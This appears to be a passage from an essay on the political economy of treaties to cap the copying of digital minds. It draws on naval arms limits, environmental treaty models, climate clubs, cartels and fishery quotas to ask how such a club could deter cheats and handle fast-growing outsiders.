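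The same willingness to die makes a superorganism hard to deter. In Shulman's example, a power can destroy its rival with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would regard that as a terrible risk, but a superorganism would see it as much like the daily deletion of copies, as long as it could rebuild the hardware. Growing back from 10 percent takes about 3.3 doublings, so a superorganism whose industry doubled every six months would recover in under two years.

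In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one original, the group also loses what specialists learn on the job, because there may be no easy way to merge their minds. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits more easily. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

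This is a good reply to the prediction that superorganisms will take over the economy. It does less to refute Shulman's claim about enforcement, because a police force does not have to be innovative and might be worth having even if it were expensive. But Hanson's point about learning does apply to inspectors who keep returning to a saved state. A cheat that found a way to fool one of them could fool every copy, and could try again after each reset. The teams would need a way to pass on what they learned about new tricks without passing on the secrets they saw.

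A cheat could also be dangerous without being a superorganism that spans a whole civilization. Hanson concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to share values. One such group controlling a state's weapons might be enough to make threats of mass destruction ineffective. An agreement would then have to prevent breaches physically, for example by controlling chips, instead of relying on fear of the consequences.

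### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is one of the best historical tests, because five great powers capped an arms race with no higher authority to enforce the deal. After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning expensive fleets. The treaty limited the total tonnage of each signatory's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers.

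| Power | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons | Cruisers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total limit |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total limit |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No total limit |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total limit |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed to build no capital ships for ten years, and they scrapped or cancelled dozens. The treaty stopped the battleship race until shortly before it expired.

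After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, and the major navies soon began building up to those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on how to restrict cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. A cap on digital minds could have the same effect. The powers would compete to build faster minds if the cap counted minds, or to fit more minds on each chip if it counted chips.

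The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others when it laid down a new capital ship or carrier, how large the ship was and when it was finished. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the parties could count each other's ships with confidence, but they had no way to check the tonnage. Japan and Italy both built cruisers well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. The British got a close look at one of these, the Italian *Gorizia*, only in 1936, months before the treaty expired, when an explosion on board forced it into the dockyard at Gibraltar.

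The agreement ended because Japan no longer wanted it, not because of small breaches of this kind. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented a limit of three-fifths of the American and British fleets, and they gained influence after the London treaty and Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded equality, but the United States and Britain refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In the notation of the repeated game, C had fallen too low for Japan's leaders, and the only punishment for leaving was a new naval race.

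That punishment came slowly. Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937, and for most of the following war American intelligence underestimated the size of its guns. The United States authorised an enormous expansion of its own navy in 1940, but many of the new ships would take years to complete. Japanese planners could see that their position would get worse every year, and in December 1941 they attacked while they still had a chance. The *Yamato* entered service the same month, four years after work on it began. In four years, a hidden industry that doubled every six months would grow 256-fold, and it would need to grow only 64-fold to go from 1.5 percent of the world's computing power to parity.

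## Whether newcomers can be admitted or kept out

The five powers that signed the Washington treaty owned nearly all the world's modern battleships, so they had little to fear from anyone else. A group that agreed to limit its digital minds would be less secure, because an outsider too small to matter today could match it within a few years. Better inspection of members would not help, because the outsider never agreed to the limits.

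### Who could enter, and how fast

Entrants need not be states. They differ in what they start with and in what the club could still deny them.

| Entrant | What it starts with | What the club could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| A state that never signed | Territory, power stations and an army | Chips, trade and investment |
| A private project | Hardware in a state that does not enforce the cap | Chips and customers; the club could also put pressure on the host state |
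| Copies that split from a member | The member's own skills, secrets and perhaps computers | Electricity, if the computers are still on the member's territory |
| An independent colony | Local resources and distance from inspectors, unless a nightwatchman came along | Very little, once the colony can make its own equipment |
| Another civilization | An economy that developed without the club | Nothing |

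Copies that split from a member are the least familiar kind of newcomer. Suppose a government licenses a million copies of one engineer to run its power grid, and they gradually come to see themselves as a separate people. They already have the training and access to hardware that other entrants would need years to acquire, and the government that made them has broken no rule. A private project could also begin legally, for example as an asteroid-mining company that uses what it mines to build more mining machines.

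Now suppose an outsider's economy is 1 percent the size of the club's and doubles every year, while the members hold themselves to 3 percent growth. If s is the outsider's starting size relative to the club, g its growth rate and h the club's, the outsider catches up after

t = ln(1/s) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

years. Here that is ln(100) / ln(2/1.03), or about 6.9 years. For the first half of that time the danger is easy to overlook, because after three and a half years the outsider is still only a tenth of the club's size. An outsider that started a hundred times smaller would need only seven years more. If the club let itself grow by 50 percent a year, the original seven years would become sixteen.

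An outsider confined to a small country might run out of land or energy before it caught up, but one that could reach unclaimed resources in space would not face that limit for a long time.

### Why restraint rewards those who stay out

A population cap makes it more profitable to stay out of the agreement. Suppose a digital mind costs $100 a year to run, and a cap keeps the yearly wage for its work at $50,000. An outsider that sells the work of unlicensed copies to members earns almost $50,000 a year on each copy. If everyone copied freely, wages would fall towards $100 and the outsider would earn almost nothing. Expansion treaties also reward staying out, because outsiders can take any asteroid that members agree to leave alone.

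Environmental treaties have a similar problem. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries would stay in a treaty if no outside authority could make them. A paper for the FAO, the food and agriculture agency of the United Nations, works through such a model with ten identical countries. Each country i chooses an amount of restraint qᵢ, such as a cut in pollution, and its net benefit is

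wQ − cqᵢ²/2

where Q is everyone's restraint added together. A country therefore benefits from all restraint but pays only for its own. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, a country acting alone chooses 40 units. Countries that sign choose whatever is best for the signatories as a group, so each does more as others join.

| Countries that sign | Restraint by each signatory | Net benefit to each signatory | Net benefit to each outsider |
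|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

If all ten countries sign, each gets 20,000, but a country that leaves gets 32,600 if the other nine stay. Countries keep leaving until three signatories remain. Each of the three gets 4,600 and would get the same after leaving, so none gains by leaving. Each outsider gets 6,200 and would get only 5,600 as a fourth signatory, so none wants to join. The treaty of three achieves only about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

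In this model, the only punishment for leaving is that the remaining signatories do less. When many countries take part, each departure harms the rest only slightly, so they cut back only slightly, which is too weak a punishment to keep anyone in. With other assumptions about costs and benefits, a large treaty can survive, but only if countries would do nearly as much without it. Few signatories remain when cooperation would bring the largest gains. Barrett found the same discouraging result for large groups in a version where countries meet repeatedly and can punish one another, as in the repeated game between two powers.

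FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives a real example of a large treaty requiring less of its members. The worldwide plant protection convention has 81 signatories and is weaker than one regional agreement on the same subject. Signatories to the regional agreement must do their best to apply the import measures that a joint committee recommends by majority vote.

*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) finds that even three countries can be too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 can cooperate on others. A cap on digital minds might start with an advantage, because only a few powers can currently make or buy advanced chips in large numbers, and a treaty among three of them could cover most of the world's computers. But the outsiders in Barrett's model never grow. In a replication race, outsiders would take advantage of the members' restraint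 to grow, so staying out would become more attractive every year.

### Making outsiders pay

The economist William Nordhaus thinks a treaty can keep many members if it penalises outsiders. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he proposes that members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He calls the tariff an external penalty because it uses the benefits of trade to influence a decision about the climate.

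His example is the United States deciding whether to join the other rich countries in a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. The figures are American gains or losses in billions of dollars a year.

| | The United States joins | The United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Tariff of 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off outside, where it benefits from other countries' cuts and makes hardly any of its own. The tariff makes it $44.1 billion better off inside, but $36.7 billion of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge countries that stay out. This part of the gain would vanish once everyone had joined, and the only remaining reason to stay in would be the fear of being the one country outside.

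Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model of fifteen regions. With no tariff, no region joined the coalition at any price, and a coalition that started with the members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, always collapsed. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent was enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every region in, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target while the cost of facing a tariff does not. A coalition could therefore enforce a loose cap on copying more easily than a tight one.

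The scheme depends on members being able to penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. Small tariffs meet this condition because they improve the terms on which members trade. Nordhaus also assumes that countries change trade law to permit the tariffs and that outsiders do not retaliate. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) predicts that a World Trade Organization panel would uphold the version of the club it proposes, but acknowledges that the law is unclear.

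Retaliation may matter less than Nordhaus feared. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) let outsiders retaliate with tariffs and still found that every country would join if the club set its carbon price at the right level. That level depended on the founders' market power. A club founded by the European Union alone achieved 33 percent of the ideal cut in emissions, while one founded by the European Union, the United States and China achieved 68 percent.

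These are models, and no club has tried the scheme at this scale. The nearest real case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The protocol also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Poor countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that richer members paid into. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

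It is hard to tell how much the trade limits contributed to this success, because the fund and the arrival of affordable substitutes also helped. But Nordhaus cites a review in which Barrett found that very few treaties of this kind get countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and that the exceptions use external penalties.

The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol worked because a country outside it would have lost suppliers and customers. A ban on selling chips to outsiders could work the same way as long as the outsiders could not make their own. But digital minds may be harder to replace than CFCs were. Refrigerators work as well without CFCs, while a power that gives up extra digital minds loses the work they would have done, unless AI tools that are not minds can do it.

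### When an outsider needs no trade

Tariffs are also weak against fast growth because they may lower an outsider's income without slowing its growth. Suppose the club stops trading with the outsider that doubles every year, and the outsider permanently loses 10 percent of its output. It would then catch up with the club only two months later than otherwise. Losing half its output would delay it by about a year, and losing 90 percent by three and a half years.

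Only a penalty that slows an outsider's growth can keep it small. For now, the club could do this by withholding advanced chips, the machines that make them, or the use of launch sites. An outsider whose digital minds had learned to build their own chips, robots and power stations would need none of these.

The club could instead offer to defend new members, recognise their property in space or guarantee them part of the cosmic commons. Such offers are worth most while the outsider is weak, since one that expects to be the strongest party in seven years may see no reason to accept protection or a small share. Nordhaus says a successful club must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to its members. Excluding an outsider from unclaimed asteroids would probably mean stopping its spacecraft by force.

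### What brings cartels down

Cartels also reward outsiders by keeping prices high. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of how long cartels last and what ends them. They last about five years on average, but many collapse within a year, others last five to ten, and a few survive for decades.

Levenstein and Suslow compared case studies of fifty cartels in nineteen industries and found that cheating ended fewer than one in ten, though Stigler's argument about secret discounts might suggest that it ends most. Entry ended just over a third, and disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter. In wider surveys, internal conflict accounts for 24 to 59 percent of breakdowns, but that category combines disagreements with cheating. None of the samples is random, since prosecutors and historians choose which cartels to examine. Even so, the case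 studies suggest that entry may be the greatest danger to a club even after it has solved the problem of cheating.

The cartels that lasted tended to control something newcomers needed. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown. Diamond mines are scarce, and the cartel sold through a joint agency, which made it hard for anyone to sell outside it. In the nineteenth century, American salt producers tried many legal and illegal ways to limit output, but each arrangement collapsed within two years because new producers could enter easily.

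Advanced chips are currently hard for newcomers to produce, more like diamonds than salt, but fast copying could change that by giving an outsider as many engineers as its computers could run. Fast growth may itself make agreement harder. One study in the review found that companies are less likely to collude in rapidly growing markets than in moderately growing ones, perhaps because rapid growth attracts new competitors.

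Shipping cartels sometimes let newcomers in and sometimes tried to ruin them. A British cartel was more likely to accept newcomers whose owners had high social status. In a typical price war, a cartel might halve its prices for three months in the ports the newcomer served. A club could fight an entrant in a similar way, by copying enough minds to push wages below what the entrant needed to keep growing. But the club would have to suspend its cap, and the tactic would achieve nothing against an entrant that worked only for itself.

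### Sharing a fixed total with latecomers

International fisheries bodies divide a limited catch among their members and regularly have to decide what to give new members. The 1995 United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement opens these bodies to any state with a "real interest" in the fishery. *Info paper on terminologies used in fisheries allocation discussions* (2022), from the Australian research centre ANCORS, notes that nobody has clearly defined this term. It also cites the view that unfair division of the catch is among the biggest threats to the bodies' stability.

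The OECD's *Quota Allocation in International Fisheries* (2009) explains that shares generally follow past catches. This favours established members and gives an outsider a reason to fish as hard as it can before applying. An FAO review from the early 2000s describes several ways of dealing with newcomers. The organisation for the north-west Atlantic told them that it had already allocated its stocks in full, so they could hope only for a share of other stocks once those recovered. The Atlantic tuna commission adopted new criteria that went beyond past catches, but it did not say which mattered most.

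The tuna commission for the eastern Pacific had a closed register of large fishing vessels, so a newcomer had to buy a vessel already on it or arrange a transfer. *Regional Vessel Registries and Limited Access Programs* recommends such registers partly because a limit on the total catch does not stop members from racing one another for the fish. A register of licensed computers could let newcomers join a cap on copying without raising the total. This would work only if newcomers preferred buying a place to building outside the system, and they could build a population of copies much faster than a fishing fleet.

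A newcomer can enter without waiting for permission, as Iceland did in the north-east Atlantic mackerel fishery. After the fish had spread into its waters, Iceland gave itself a quota of 147,547 tonnes, according to IceNews' *Iceland sets mackerel quota* (2014). Ten years later, Norway, the Faroe Islands and the United Kingdom made a deal among themselves, according to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024).

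Separate quotas can easily add up to more than the stock can sustain. Scientists advised a mackerel catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, twice their previous advice of about 174,000, according to Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as a cut of 11 percent. The two reports can both be right if the cut is measured from an actual catch of nearly 400,000 tonnes, more than double what scientists had advised.

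An outsider can later become an enforcer, as Iceland has. *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (Perishable News, 2026) reports that Iceland, the European Union and the United Kingdom now close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than the agreed limit allows. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that British fishermen and processors still want a wider agreement. The mackerel states had years to settle the dispute because no fleet could double every month, as a population of digital minds might. Closing ports also works only because ships have to land their fish somewhere, whereas an outsider's digital minds could work entirely inside its own borders.

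The fishers of Alanya avoided this dispute by keeping their group closed. Ostrom reports that each September they listed every licensed fisher and left copies of this list and of the agreed fishing spots with the mayor and the local police. A fisher who found someone else in his spot at dawn knew at once who was cheating, and others would support him because their own turns depended on the same rules. In Bodrum, another Turkish port Ostrom studied, early profits attracted new trawlers and other boats, no comparable system took hold, and fishing became less and less profitable.

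The Alanya system worked mainly because the number of fishers stayed limited and the person harmed by a breach was there to see it. Neither condition would hold under fast copying without further measures. A licence holder that could copy itself would soon need more turns than the system had, unless all the copies shared one licence, and nobody would be present at a data centre to notice an extra million minds. The fishers also had the support of a state that issued the licences and could remove intruders, whereas a club of major powers would have to do both itself.

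### Entrants from other stars

A club that covered all of humanity could still meet an outsider. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with observing that the problem of competition will return whenever civilizations from different planets meet. Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that a civilization that had banned expansion would then be at a great disadvantage against one that had spread as fast as it could. He expects such a meeting in roughly a billion years, if humanity lasts that long, and doubts that such a distant danger would change anyone's policy.

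How much a club would lose depends on the kind of restraint it chose. Suppose two civilizations start two billion light-years apart, spread towards each other at almost the speed of light, and meet halfway, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If one had waited a million years before starting, the border would be half a million light-years closer to its home, a loss of 0.05 percent of the distance it would otherwise have covered. With a speed limit of 90 percent of light speed, it would lose about 5 percent. With a permanent ban on leaving home, it would lose nearly everything.

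The prospect of aliens is therefore an argument against permanent bans, but hardly against waiting a few centuries to agree on rules. It also counts slightly against speed limits, although a civilization that saved resources by travelling more slowly might be better able to defend its border.

### Admit, exclude or lift the cap

Once an outsider on Earth or in the solar system is growing fast, a club has three main ways to respond.

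| Response | What members preserve | What they give up | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the entrant | The cap | Part of their own shares | The entrant expects to do better outside |
| Exclude it by force | The cap and their shares | Peace, and much of the entrant's freedom | The entrant can hide or defend itself |
| Lift the cap | Their strength relative to the entrant | The benefits of restraint | Members start too late or grow too slowly |

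Existing members give up the least if they admit newcomers early. If five members share a cap of 10 million minds equally, letting in a sixth reduces each share from 2 million to about 1.7 million. But a rule of equal shares would encourage members to split in two and groups of copies to declare independence. Shares in proportion to size would encourage outsiders to grow before applying, just as fishery quotas based on past catches encourage outsiders to fish more before joining. The outsider in the earlier example could claim a share ten times as large by waiting three and a half years. A club could avoid both problems by basing shares on each party's size on a fixed date in the past, or on its human population.

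Settling these rules before anyone applied would also help. In their later study of cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were significantly less likely to break up if they had a plan for handling changes in demand, and more likely to break up if they resorted to retaliation.

Lifting the cap defeats the purpose of the club, but members may not have to lift it if the threat of doing so deters outsiders. The London naval treaty of 1930 contained a version of this threat. It let members exceed their limits if a country outside the treaty built enough ships to endanger them, and a successor treaty had similar provisions. In 1938, after Japan had refused to reveal what it was building, Britain, the United States and France raised their limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

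Suppose a club announces that it will match any outsider's growth once that outsider reaches a tenth of the club's size. If both then double every year, the outsider stays at a tenth, so it may as well join. For the threat to be believable, members need factories and computers they can expand quickly. This ability to expand would also make it easier for a member to break the cap, which is the problem Forethought found in Plan A.

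Force is most effective while the entrant is small, but the case for using it is also weakest then. At 1 percent of the club's size, a future rival looks much like any poor country that is catching up. If the club waits for clearer evidence, the entrant may be able to fight back. An outsider that expects an attack also has a reason to arm itself or hide its growth, which makes it look more dangerous.

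A club can put pressure on outsiders without becoming a world authority. Members that refuse to sell chips to an outsider are deciding what to do with their own goods, and members that destroy a data centre to stop an attack are fighting the kind of war that sovereign states have always fought. The club becomes a world authority when it treats its cap as binding on everyone, including those who never accepted it, and intends to enforce it permanently. It would then have to inspect computers in other countries, approve every launch into space and prevent any outsider from becoming strong enough to refuse.

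A club with those powers would have the supremacy that distinguishes Bostrom's singleton from an ordinary alliance, even if each government still collected its own taxes. Outsiders would live under its laws without having voted for them. If the club first offered them a seat and a fair share, it would need force less often, but outsiders who may not decline the offer would still be under its rule.
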